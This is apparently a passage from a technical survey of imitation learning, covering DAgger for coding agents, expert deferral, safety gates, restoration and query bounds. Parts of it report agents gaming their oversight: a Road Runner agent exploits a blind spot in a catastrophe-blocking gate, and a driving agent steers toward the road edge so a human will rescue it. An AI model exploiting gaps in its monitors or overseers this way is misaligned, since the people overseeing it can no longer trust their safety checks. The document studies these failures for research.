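When the expert is a language model, no human has to do the labelling. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to agents that fix reported bugs in real software. The state is the bug report plus everything that has happened so far. Each step is one turn, in which the model may write reasoning and call a tool, for example to search a file, edit it or run a test. The expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen3 family, and the imitators were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

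In each of five rounds, the agents attempted 512 tasks, with at most 100 turns per task. Before each turn, either the expert or the imitator was chosen at random to act, with the expert chosen 100% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. The expert labelled every turn, whoever acted, and the imitator trained on those labels.

Li and colleagues also tested a schedule in which the imitator acts alone for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the expert then finishes the task. This is similar to an earlier method, on-policy expert corrections.

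They compared both schedules with three other ways to train the same models:

- **Cloning:** the imitator trains on the expert's own attempts, keeping only the 684 whose final code passed the tests.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the imitator makes eight attempts at each of 293 tasks and learns from the test results, using an algorithm called GRPO.
- **On-policy distillation:** the imitator acts alone, and the expert's probabilities for each token serve as the training signal.

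On-policy distillation also trains on the imitator's own states, but it needs the expert's probabilities. DAgger needs only the expert's actions, so the expert can be a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check each fix. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

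| Training | 4B imitator | 8B imitator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, imitator first, then expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points for the two imitators, or about 18 and 17 tasks. If the results were independent, chance would typically separate two equally good agents by nearly 3 points on a test of this size. The ranking was the same for both imitators, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the lead is not large. On a second test of 100 held-out tasks, the lead was one task for the smaller model and three for the larger. DAgger's lead over cloning was larger, at 4.4 and 6.4 points on the main test.

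Li and colleagues found that the untrained 4B model submitted a fix for only 52% of the tasks. After cloning, distillation or DAgger, it submitted one for about 98%. Learning to submit a fix was therefore a large part of what all three methods taught, and DAgger's advantage came from better fixes.

To measure distribution shift, Li and colleagues let the 4B imitator attempt 100 tasks alone and compared its token probabilities with the expert's at every point it reached. Their measure, the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. During cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 with further training. Under both DAgger schedules, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there, ending roughly 20% lower than under cloning.

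This measure is close to the on-policy error rate in the linear bound, adapted to stochastic policies. Li and colleagues interpret the rise during cloning as covariate shift, meaning that the imitator was reaching states its training data didn't cover. That is plausible, but overfitting to a limited set of demonstrations could also cause the rise. Comparing the measure with disagreement on the expert's own states would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment didn't vary task length, so it doesn't test whether the loss grows linearly or quadratically with length.

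The procedure also differs from the version of DAgger that the theorem covers. The imitator trained on each new batch alone, not on all the data collected so far, and Li and colleagues discarded attempts that ended without a valid submission. More importantly, the theorem requires the expert's average share of control to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues can show that mixed control produces states close to the imitator's own only when the expert's share is below about 1/H, or 1% for a 100-turn task. In Li and colleagues' procedure, it never fell below 60%. At 60%, the chance that the imitator acts for five turns in a row from any given point is about 1%, so the training data contain few examples of the imitator drifting for long without help. The expert was correcting most attempts as well as labelling them, and the results don't show how much of the improvement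 came from each.

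## What changes when the expert acts instead of only labelling

In the coding-agent experiment, the expert both labels and acts. Its labels can only improve a later policy, but when it acts, it removes a mistake from the current episode, even if nobody trains on the correction.

### What the imitator learns from a deferral

When the expert only labels, every mistake the learner makes during training has its full effect. This is harmless in a video game. For real vehicles, *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) proposes a variant of DAgger in which the human takes control instead of only labelling.

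Executing the expert's answer does not speed up learning in the worst case. The lower bounds that Foster and colleagues prove for online learning still hold if the learner can see the expert's action before choosing its own.

Blocking unsafe actions can also make a system safe while the policy that proposes them stays unsafe. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched agents play Atari games and replaced any catastrophic action before it reached the game. The agents learned by trial and error, not by imitation, and received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. In Pong, where the researchers had declared the bottom of the screen off limits, the network blocked every catastrophe, but the agent still attempted about one per hundred episodes long after it had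 mastered the game. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices, which suggests that further training kept erasing what the agent had learned from the penalties.

Deferral can even make the policy worse. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated driving agent while a human sat at a steering wheel, ready to take over. The agent learned to value the human's actions above its own rejected ones, and it was normally also penalized for triggering a takeover. Without that penalty, it learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, where the human would rescue it. When tested without the human, it completed none of its routes, while agents trained with the penalty completed 83%. The result without the penalty comes from a single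 run, but in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) warn of the same problem in an earlier system where a trained policy took over instead of a human.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a 2021 paper on gates of this kind, gives a bound for what happens when the gate is removed:

chance of failure without the gate ≤ chance of failure with it + chance that the ungated policy would trigger it

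If the system succeeds in every episode but its gate would fire in 63% of them, this guarantees only that the imitator alone would fail in at most 63%. To trust the imitator on its own, we need the system to do well and the gate to fire rarely.

### A gate that misses some mistakes

Now suppose the gate stays in place, and consider only the current episode. On states the expert reaches, the imitator would make a mistake with probability ε per step, and the gate misses a share m of those mistakes. The system executes a mistake only when the gate misses one, which happens with probability mε per step.

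Until that first happens, the system has acted exactly as the expert would, so the first-mistake argument for cloned policies applies with mε in place of ε:

loss ≤ mε × H(H + 1)/2

With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and a 10% miss rate, the bound falls from 5.05 points to about 0.5. The gate makes the coefficient ten times smaller, but the bound is still quadratic in H, so doubling the horizon still roughly quadruples it.

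For the gate alone to keep error growth linear in the horizon H, its miss rate m would have to shrink in proportion to 1/H. If missing 10% of would-be mistakes is acceptable on a 100-step task, the gate could miss only 1% on a 1000-step task. There is no reason to expect the gate to miss fewer mistakes just because the task is longer, and a longer task may give the system more chances to reach states that the gate has never seen.

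Saunders and colleagues ran into this problem in the game Road Runner. An early gate worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no gate. The agent had found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the gate failed to detect the danger, and dying there let it replay part of the first level and collect more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the gate's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Their final gate reduced deaths from 5 per thousand frames to 0.1 per thousand, a factor of 50.

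A cloned policy has no such incentive, because it doesn't learn from the reward. It can still drift by accident into a state the gate fails to flag, since a state unfamiliar to the imitator may also be unfamiliar to a gate trained on similar data.

The miss rate also depends on how soon a mistake becomes visible. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand would prevent it, and they tested only catastrophes of this kind. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. A gate that responds only to visible danger acts too late to block that error.

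### Restoring a familiar state

The bound still grows with the square of the horizon because it assumes that every step after the first missed mistake is lost. That assumption no longer holds if the expert can bring the system back to a familiar state.

Suppose the expert checks the car every L steps. If the car has gone astray, the expert puts it back where a well-driven car would be at that point. Each block of L steps then starts from a familiar state, so we can apply the first-mistake bound to each block separately. A block loses at most εL(L + 1)/2 points, and there are H/L blocks, so

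loss ≤ εH(L + 1)/2, or about εHL/2

There are at most about εH errors, and each one spoils about half a block of L steps on average, so the bound is about εHL/2 spoiled steps. For a fixed L, this is linear in H. If nobody checks until the end of the episode, L equals H and the bound is quadratic in H again.

The details of how the expert restores the car change the bound's coefficient, but the bound still grows linearly with H. If the expert notices each error exactly L steps after it happens, each error spoils about L steps and the bound is about εHL. If driving back takes r steps, this adds at most εHr. Growth can stay linear even if the expert overlooks some errors. If each check misses a stray car 10% of the time, independently of earlier checks, the car stays astray for an extra ninth of a block on average. The bound becomes quadratic in H again only if one miss makes later misses much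 more likely, as when a gate never fires in the kind of state that the miss led to.

Unlike DAgger's linear bound, the bound for an expert who acts uses the imitator's error rate on the expert's states, which a developer can estimate from held-out recordings. But the expert has to be available in every episode, whereas a DAgger imitator eventually acts without the expert.

Li, Peng and Zhou prove a guarantee for their driving system that depends on a similar assumption. Suppose that in every state the human acts unsafely with probability at most e, and that an unsafe action by the agent gets past the human with probability at most κ. Each executed action is then unsafe with probability at most e + κ. Over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the expected number of unsafe actions is at most (e + κ)/(1 − γ), which is linear in the horizon. (Their theorem includes another term with a second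 horizon factor, but this shorter argument doesn't need it.)

The condition must hold "in every state", including the states that follow a miss, so the human must still notice trouble there and a safe action must still exist. For example, a car already sliding into the barrier has no safe action. Their formal definition of κ is also weaker than the probability used here. It measures how many unsafe actions the human would let through, not how often the agent picks one, so it is adequate only if the agent's choices are spread out, but the Road Runner agent concentrated on a single gap in its gate.

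In the experiment, the human decided 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, and the supervised system had about 30 collisions. The strongest trial-and-error baseline had about 2,770, but it trained for a million steps. The supervised system therefore had 1.0 collisions per thousand steps and the baseline had 2.8, so much of the difference in the totals comes from the baseline's longer training. The per-step comparison is somewhat unfair to the supervised system, though, because all its steps came from early training, when an agent drives worst.

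### Teaching the imitator to restore itself

An expert who takes over when a system is in trouble often continues towards the goal from the system's current state. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), when failure looked imminent, the operator instead moved the robot back to the kind of state that appears early in ordinary demonstrations (a "recovery"), and then completed the current sub-task from there (a "correction"). The episode then ended, because any later states would have resulted from a mixture of human and robot control, and the robot might never reach such states by itself.

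The robot trained on both parts, so it could learn to restore a familiar state without the operator. This should be easier to learn than the task itself because it takes less precision. For example, a shirt may lie on the table in many acceptable positions before the robot inserts a hanger, but the hanger has to go into the collar correctly. Once the robot has returned the shirt to any of those positions, it can try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, independently, the probability of three failures in a row is about 6%.

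On the full shirt-hanging task, the trained robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after five hours of data collection. An earlier project had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but it used a different robot, so the comparison is weak evidence for the size of the improvement. In their own comparison on the same task, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations and outperformed takeovers in the style of *HG-DAgger*. Ordinary demonstrations rarely show recovery. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.68% of episodes contained any.

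Restoration isn't always possible, and evaluation trials in this experiment ended at the first irrecoverable failure. For language-model agents, restoration is also incomplete. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, a 2025 paper on coding agents, the expert takes over partway through an attempt and can repair the code, but it must continue from a context that still contains the imitator's earlier reasoning and actions.

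### A gate and restoration compared over 100 steps

A 100-step episode illustrates the two kinds of protection numerically. Each step is unfamiliar to the imitator with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The imitator errs on half of the unfamiliar steps and never on familiar ones, so ε = 0.005. Without restoration, an executed mistake spoils that step and all later ones, and the gate does not call the expert after a miss.

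If q is the probability of executing a mistake at each step, the average number of spoiled steps is

S(H, q) = H − ((1 − q)/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^H)

With no deferral, q is 0.005. A gate that defers single steps and misses 10% of the would-be mistakes reduces q to 0.0005. If there is no gate but the expert puts the car back every 10 steps, there are H/10 separate blocks, so the average is (H/10) × S(10, 0.005). This assumes that the expert notices every error at the check and that putting the car back takes no time.

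| Average spoiled steps | H = 100 | H = 200 | H = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 21.5 | 74.0 | 802 |
| Per-step gate, 10% misses | 2.5 | 9.7 | 213 |
| No gate, restoration every 10 steps | 2.7 | 5.4 | 27 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.55 | 2.7 |

The gate and the restoration look about equally good at 100 steps, but at 1000 steps the gate leaves almost eight times as many spoiled steps as the restoration. The approximation εHL/2 gives 2.5 for restoration at H = 100, close to the exact 2.7.

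A developer who tested both on short episodes could easily choose the wrong one for long episodes. If the gate could still detect trouble after a miss and the expert could then repair it, the values in the second row would also grow linearly.

### How much of the expert's time each unit takes

Suppose now that the gate perfectly predicts which steps will be unfamiliar, and that the unit of deferral can be a step, a block or a whole episode. The gate gives the expert every unit that contains at least one unfamiliar step. No mistakes remain with any of the three units, so they differ only in how much expert effort they require.

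If each unit has B steps and a step is unfamiliar with probability p, a unit contains an unfamiliar step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B. An episode has H/B units, so on average:

- handovers = (H/B) × (1 − (1 − p)^B)
- expert steps = H × (1 − (1 − p)^B)

With H = 100 and p = 0.01, this gives:

| Unit of deferral | Handovers per episode | Expert steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1 |
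| Block of 10 steps | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Whole episode | 0.63 | 63.4 |

When episodes average one unfamiliar step each, an expert who can only take over whole episodes has to take over 63% of them. Compared with taking over single steps, this uses 63 times as many expert steps and reduces handovers by only 37%. Blocks of 10 steps hardly reduce handovers, because two unfamiliar steps rarely fall in the same block. These results assume that unfamiliar steps occur independently. If they cluster, one handover can cover several of them, and larger units look better, especially when each handover takes a long time.

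The assumption of independence also conflicts with that of perfect foresight. If each step is independently unfamiliar with the same probability, nothing at the start of an episode can indicate whether an unfamiliar step will come later. A real gate that defers whole episodes would therefore have to give the expert every episode or none, while a gate that defers single steps only has to recognize an unfamiliar step when it arrives.

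In this example, recognizing unfamiliar steps is enough for the larger units too. If the expert takes over at the first unfamiliar step and continues to the end of the unit, no mistakes remain, and the average number of expert steps falls from 9.6 to 5.3 for blocks and from 63.4 to 37.2 for episodes.

Even recognition takes work that the table doesn't include. The person in the Atari experiments watched every frame during the first phase. The guardian in Peng and colleagues' system accepts the agent's action if the expert policy would choose it with at least a certain probability, so it must run the expert at every step. Human gating is also imperfectly timed, since Li, Peng and Zhou found that drivers usually intervened somewhat later than the faulty action.

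A learned gate can replace the person, but it needs examples of mistakes to train on. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or just over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Training a gate therefore takes more human time when the imitator makes fewer mistakes.

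The table also assumes that the expert can continue correctly from any state. What this requires depends on the unit of deferral. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, point out that an expert can take over a single token only if it can predict the next token from a partial text. Not every expert can do the equivalent in its own task. For example, a standard solver for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) can't choose just the next city, but it can complete a route that another program has started. An expert that receives the whole episode needs neither ability, because it starts from the beginning.

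Even when the expert can continue, it may act badly, although by definition it makes no mistakes. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, a 2023 paper on learning with a flawed teacher, describes a cautious driver that always follows the vehicle in front. An agent guarded by that driver can never finish overtaking, even if it has learned how.

Suppose the expert causes an accident on 0.1% of the steps it decides. Deferring single steps then leads to about one expert-caused accident per 1000 episodes, compared with about 10 for blocks of 10 steps and about 63 for whole episodes.

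## Deferring one step at a time

The comparison of steps, blocks and whole episodes assumed a gate that recognizes every unfamiliar step. If the expert is deterministic and the problem is realizable, a learner can build a gate that never misses a mistake, but the learner may have to ask the expert very often.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning in which inputs arrive one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set tolerance of the truth or say "I don't know". It observes the correct answer only after saying "I don't know". A single wrong answer fails the run. The learner must keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit and the number of "I don't know" responses below a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The guarantee therefore covers inputs that depend on the learner's own earlier behavior,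 as the states of an episode do.

When an imitator driving a car outputs "don't know," it defers to the expert for one step. The car executes the expert's action, and the imitator trains on it. The imitator acts alone only when it is right, so the car stays in states the expert would reach. Errors therefore cannot compound, and the loss is zero for any horizon.

### Mistakes against don't-knows

Suppose the learner starts with 1,024 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Each policy specifies whether to brake in each state. The learner acts when all the remaining candidates agree on the action. Otherwise, it defers, and the expert's action rules out at least one candidate. This method, called enumeration, leads to at most 1,023 deferrals in total, however many episodes the learner drives.

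For a worst case, suppose a road has 1,024 positions and the expert brakes at exactly one of them, just before a hidden dip. The learner has one candidate policy for each position. It must defer at every new position, and it rules out only one candidate each time the expert doesn't brake. A learner that may guess would do much better here, since it would never brake and would make only one mistake.

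Guessing also works well in general. If the learner never says "I don't know" and always acts as the majority of the remaining candidates would, each mistake rules out at least half of them. With 1,024 (2^10) candidates, it makes at most 10 mistakes.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, prove a trade-off between these extremes. With |Π| candidates and k permitted mistakes, a learner needs at most

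(k + 1) × |Π|^(1/(k + 1))

don't-knows. For k = 1 and 1,024 candidates, this gives 64. The learner looks at the smaller of the two camps in each state. If it contains at least 32 candidates, the learner defers, which rules out at least 32 of them and so can happen at most 32 times. If the smaller camp has fewer than 32 candidates, the learner follows the larger one. If that turns out to be a mistake, fewer than 32 candidates remain, and the learner can finish by enumeration.

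Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the total to about √(2|Π|), or 45. This is also the number of drops needed, in the worst case, to solve a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor of a 1,024-story building from which an egg survives a fall. After the first egg breaks, they have to go up one floor at a time, just as the learner has to ask about every disagreement after its one mistake.

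How many mistakes should a developer permit? It depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a deferral, and here the horizon matters. An irreversible mistake may cost up to H points, and a recoverable one at most about μ. In this illustration, a deferral costs one unit and a point of lost reward also counts as one unit:

| Mistakes permitted | Don't-knows, at most | Total if a mistake costs 1 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
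|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 45 | 46 | 50 | 145 | 1,045 |
| 2 | 30 | 32 | 40 | 230 | 2,030 |
| 3 | 22 | 25 | 37 | 322 | 3,022 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With μ = 1, the learner should never ask. With μ = 5, permitting three mistakes gives the lowest total in the table. If mistakes are irreversible, permitting one is best at H = 100, but at H = 1000 the learner should ask whenever it has any doubt. This last switch, to asking whenever in doubt, happens when a mistake adds 978 units to the total. If the expert is a person and each handover adds 15 further units, a deferral adds 16 and the switch happens only at about 15,600. In token-level deferral, where a stronger language model supplies a single token, a deferral may add so little that asking is best even on short tasks.

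The table favors guessing in one respect. In Sayedi and colleagues' framework, the learner sees the right answer after every step, including those on which it acted alone. A deployed car doesn't get that feedback, so if it passes the dip without braking and nobody corrects it, it will repeat the mistake in every episode. The bounds on mistakes therefore hold only if a supervisor notices the mistakes or the car can detect their consequences. Enumeration needs only the answers that the learner asks for.

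The number of don't-knows also depends heavily on the kind of policy. If the right steering angle is a linear function of d measurements, d don't-knows are enough, because the learner can work out the angle for any linear combination of the measurements it has already asked about. Other policies can require far more. Suppose the expert brakes only when all the conditions in an unknown subset of n conditions hold. Li, Littman and Walsh note that a learner allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes on such rules, while one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) don't-knows. For n = 30, that is at most 31 mistakes compared with tens of thousands of don't-knows.

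Allowing a few mistakes can remove this explosion. In the mirror-image rule, the expert brakes if at least one warning sign from an unknown sublist of the n signs is present. In one method by Sayedi and colleagues, the learner asks the expert when exactly one unresolved sign is present and brakes when there are two or more. Each answer settles one sign, and each wrong decision to brake rules out at least two, so with 30 signs and M mistakes the learner asks at most 30 − 2M times. Another version makes at most 10 mistakes instead of 15, but may ask up to 45 − 3M times. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, use learners that combine the two kinds of guarantee in an agent that both explores and learns from a teacher.

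All these counts rely on realizability, the assumption that the expert's policy is among the candidates. If it isn't, the candidates may all agree on the wrong action, and the gate will not defer to the expert.

### Choosing which states to ask about

Enumeration has to deal with whatever state comes next, but a learner with a simulator can look for the states whose labels would be most informative and ask only about those. Judah and colleagues analyze learners of this kind, which query for labels rather than defer.

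Suppose the expert steers right whenever the car is to the left of some unknown line, and left otherwise. A passive learner, which receives labels for randomly drawn positions, needs on the order of 10,000 labels to reach an error rate of 1 in 10,000. An active learner repeatedly asks about the middle of the uncertain region, and each label halves that region. It needs only 14 labels, because 2^14 is more than 10,000. In favorable cases like this one, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows like 1/ε for a passive learner and only like log(1/ε) for an active learner.

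An active learner doesn't fit directly into behavioral cloning, because the expert would have to act for 39 steps to produce each state that the learner could choose from at step 40. Forward training avoids this problem because its policies for steps 1 to 39 can produce any number of states for step 40 in the simulator, without the expert. Judah and colleagues therefore replace the passive learner in forward training with an active one.

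To keep the loss below Δ points under the worst-case bound, the error rate at each step must be at most Δ/H². The learner trains H policies, so it needs

- H × N_p(Δ/H²) labels with passive learning, which is of order H³/Δ
- H × N_a(Δ/H²) labels with active learning, which is of order H log(H²/Δ) in favorable cases.

With H = 100 and Δ = 1, the first is on the order of a million labels. In the steering example, the second is 1,400. Doubling the horizon multiplies the first by 8 and the second by about 2.3. (The paper also prints a logarithm in its passive total, which contradicts the 1/ε it gives for N_p and is probably a slip.)

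Recoverability saves an active learner far fewer labels than a passive one. If μ = 1, an error rate of Δ/H per step is enough, so the passive total falls a hundredfold, to about 10,000 labels, while the active total only halves, to 700.

Active forward training still needs a separate policy for every step, whereas RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning) trains one policy for all steps. In each of H rounds, it runs the latest policy in the simulator and calls an active learner on the states from the whole episode. Early policies can end up in any state, so many early labels may be for states the expert would never reach. But each round adds one step to the part of the episode where the policy can be trusted.

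To see why, let P_t be the probability that the policy from round t matches the expert throughout the first t steps. The next policy has an average error rate of at most ε on the states that the last one reached, so its chance of erring anywhere along such an episode is at most Hε. Hence P_{t+1} is at least P_t − Hε. After H rounds, the chance of a flawless episode is at least 1 − H²ε. Every other episode loses at most H points, so

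loss ≤ εH³

This is a factor of H worse than the bound for cloning, so RAIL must reach an error rate of Δ/H³ to compensate. In the steering example, this takes 20 labels per round instead of 14, or 2,000 in total, because the extra H is inside a logarithm. If active learning needs as many labels as passive learning, RAIL's total is of order H⁴/Δ, or 100 million labels, which is a hundred times the passive total.

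Active learning doesn't save many labels when each label gives little information about other states. On the road with the hidden dip, learning that the expert doesn't brake at one position rules out only that position, so a learner has to check the positions one by one. The saving can also vanish without realizability. Judah and colleagues note that an exponential saving is possible when the error rate of the best policy in the class is small compared with the learner's target. Without realizability, RAIL's bound becomes (ε* + ε)H³, where ε* is the lowest error rate the class can reach on the worst set of states that RAIL might meet. With H = 100, an ε* of 0.001 adds 1,000 points to the bound, ten times as much as an episode can lose.

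The 2012 experiments with RAIL used logistic classifiers, so they are mainly of historical interest. A practical version of RAIL queried the expert about one state per round. To choose the state, it trained five policies on resampled data and picked one that they visited often and disagreed about. On the cart-pole task, in which a cart must keep a pole upright for 5000 steps, it reached optimal performance after 30 to 35 labels, while passive learning needed about 100 to come close. A learner that chose the most uncertain states without regard to how often they occur did badly, because it repeatedly queried states in which the pole had already fallen.

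The comparison also included confidence-based autonomy, which resembles deferral more closely. The policy runs until its confidence falls below an automatically chosen threshold, then queries the expert. It learned cart-pole about as quickly as RAIL at first, but its confidence rose too early, so it stopped querying and settled at a worse level of performance. Judah and colleagues tried several other ways of adjusting the threshold, but none worked on all four of their tasks. Unlike enumeration, a confidence threshold doesn't guarantee that the policy is right when it acts without querying the expert.

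### When the expert's answers are noisy

The discussion so far assumes that one answer settles what the expert would do in a state. If the expert's answers for the same state vary, the learner has to ask repeatedly. Li, Littman and Walsh show that to estimate the probability of one answer in a single state to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the learner may have to say "I don't know" up to 185 times. If the expert always gives the same answer, the learner only has to say it once.

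*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for deciding when to ask such an expert. The right action in a state is the one the expert chooses most often, and any other action is a mistake. The margin is the gap in probability between the expert's two most likely actions. An expert that steers left 80% of the time and right 20% has a margin of 0.6.

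Their first algorithm, SAGE, handles a series of separate states. In each one it does the following:

1. It estimates the expert's probabilities from the labels so far and takes the action that looks most likely.
2. It considers every function in its class that fits the past labels nearly as well as this estimate, and finds the largest distance w between any of them and the estimate in the current state.
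3. It requests a label if the estimated margin is so small that one of these functions might prefer a different action.

With two actions, we can write the estimate as a number between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the action and its size gives the margin. SAGE queries the expert when the size is at most w. Suppose the estimate is 0.6. If w is 0.5, every plausible function has a value of at least 0.1, so they all give the same action and SAGE doesn't query the expert. If w is 0.7, a plausible function could have a value of −0.1, which gives the other action, so SAGE queries the expert.

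SAGE adapts enumeration to noise. (A Bayesian imitator, which gives each candidate a probability, works on a similar principle.) With high probability, the true function stays among the plausible ones throughout, so SAGE acts correctly on every step where it doesn't query for a label. It can still make mistakes on steps where it does query, because it executes its own action and uses the label only for training.

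If the expert were deterministic, executing its answer on those steps would remove the remaining mistakes. With a noisy expert, this isn't clearly better than executing SAGE's own guess. If left is correct and the expert steers left 80% of the time, 20% of its answers are wrong however often the system calls it, while SAGE's guess improves as labels accumulate.

The number of questions depends on the eluder dimension of the class, which measures how many states in a row can be hard to predict from the earlier ones. It is the length of the longest sequence of states that meets the following condition for some distance β above a chosen scale: at each state, some function in the class differs from the true one by more than β, even though its squared differences on all the earlier states add up to at most β². For linear functions of d measurements, the eluder dimension is of order d. For a finite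 class, it is at most the number of functions minus one, and the hidden dip is an example of how a class can come close to that bound.

Suppose every state has a margin of more than g, the class contains |F| functions and its eluder dimension is E. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, SAGE has

- mistakes ≤ log|F| / g²
- label queries ≤ E × log|F| / g²

Neither bound grows with the number of states, apart from those logarithmic factors. With 1,024 functions and g = 0.5, the bound on mistakes is about 28. The bound on queries is about 280 for E = 10 and about 28,000 for E = 1,023. A difficult class makes SAGE query more often but doesn't increase its bound on mistakes.

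Sekhari and colleagues state the first bound in terms of regret, which weights each mistake by how strongly the expert prefers the right action. If T_g states have a margin of at most g, they add at most g × T_g to the regret and T_g to the number of queries. When states are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the query bound for a variant of SAGE uses the disagreement coefficient in place of the eluder dimension, which is never smaller. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the eluder dimension instead because it aims to find cases where the number of labels stays constant however small the target error ε, and an analysis with the disagreement coefficient adds a term of order log(1/ε).

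No rule can ask much less for every class of functions. Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound based on the star number, which is never larger than the eluder dimension and often of the same order. Their example is similar to the hidden dip. A run of T steps has √T different states. One function prefers the same action in every state, and each of the others differs from it in a single state. Any learner that asks fewer than √T questions must have a regret of at least √T on some task of this kind. Over 10,000 steps, a learner must either ask about 100 questions or have a regret of about 100 on some such task.

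### From single states to episodes

Sekhari and colleagues' second algorithm, RAVIOLI, applies SAGE's rule to imitation learning, with a separate function class for each of the H steps. A human driver may have clear preferences on an ordinary road but none in an emergency they have never met. An imitator can get into such emergencies during an episode, so it is unrealistic to assume a good margin in every state it reaches. RAVIOLI's guarantee uses only the margins on the path that the noiseless expert would take.

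If all the margins on that path exceed g and each class has the same size and eluder dimension, the totals over all episodes are, again without constants,

- loss ≤ H² × log|F| / g²
- label queries ≤ H² × E × log|F| / g²

One factor of H comes from learning H separate functions. The first bound's other factor of H is the usual worst-case loss from a single mistake.

The other factor in the second bound comes from how the proof counts queries. When the learner first asks a question in an episode, the proof counts H queries, as if the learner went on to ask at every step. Until then, the learner is still on the expert's path, where the margin assumption holds, because it is right whenever it doesn't ask. At the first question it executes its own guess, which may be wrong and take it off the path. Nothing limits how often it asks after that, because off the path the expert may have no clear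 preference and every state may be new.

With H = 100, 1,024 functions per step, g = 0.5 and E = 10, the bound is about 2.8 million queries. DAgger makes 100 queries per episode, so the bound guarantees fewer queries than DAgger only after about 28,000 episodes. The constants in the proof would make that number much higher.

The extra factor of H in the bound on queries disappears in two cases. The first is when the expert has a clear preference in every state, because the proof can then count the questions one at a time. The second is when the expert is deterministic and the system executes its answers. The car then stays on the expert's path after each question, so the bound becomes linear in H and no mistakes remain. This is a reason to defer a step to the expert instead of only having the expert label it, provided that the expert's answers are reliable enough to act on.

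Near-ties on the expert's own path are a harder problem. Suppose every episode contains one traffic cone that the expert passes on the left or the right with equal probability. The margin at that step is zero, so the query bound allows H queries per episode, which is no better than labelling every step. The bound on the loss also becomes useless, since it allows a loss of up to H points per episode even if both sides are equally safe.

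Noise in the expert's choices does strengthen the case for asking the expert at all. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task shaped like a binary tree with H levels, in which one endpoint pays more than the others. At each level, the expert takes the branch toward that endpoint with probability 0.75. A recording of the expert therefore reaches it with probability 0.75^H, which is about one in three trillion for H = 100. For a learner that has only recordings, the number needed grows exponentially with the horizon H. Sekhari and colleagues state this number as 2^H, though one case of their proof supports only (4/3)^H.

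An interactive learner can ask about the same fork in several episodes and follow the majority of the answers. By a standard bound, 74 answers per level, or 7,400 labels in total, are enough to get all 100 levels right with 99% probability. Handing each step to the expert would fail here because the system would follow the same noisy path as the recordings.

RAVIOLI's query rule takes a lot of computation with neural networks, because finding the most distant plausible function means training another network at every step. In their cart-pole experiment, Sekhari and colleagues used a simplified version of the rule and networks with a single hidden layer of four neurons. The learner improved more slowly per episode than DAgger but made far fewer queries. For the same number of queries, it did better than a learner that queried a noisy expert at every step. With a single expert, it also did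 better than one that received noiseless answers at every step. This suggests that many labels in passive training are redundant, at least on a task with four measurements and two actions.

### Recent work on the number of questions

Foster and colleagues prove that going through most episodes without asking anything doesn't help a learner in the worst case. Their lower bound for deterministic experts holds even when they count only the episodes in which the learner asks at least once, and even with μ = 1. The result doesn't limit how few questions the learner can ask within an episode, so it leaves room for methods like Li and Zhang's STAGGER, in which the learner asks about one state per episode.

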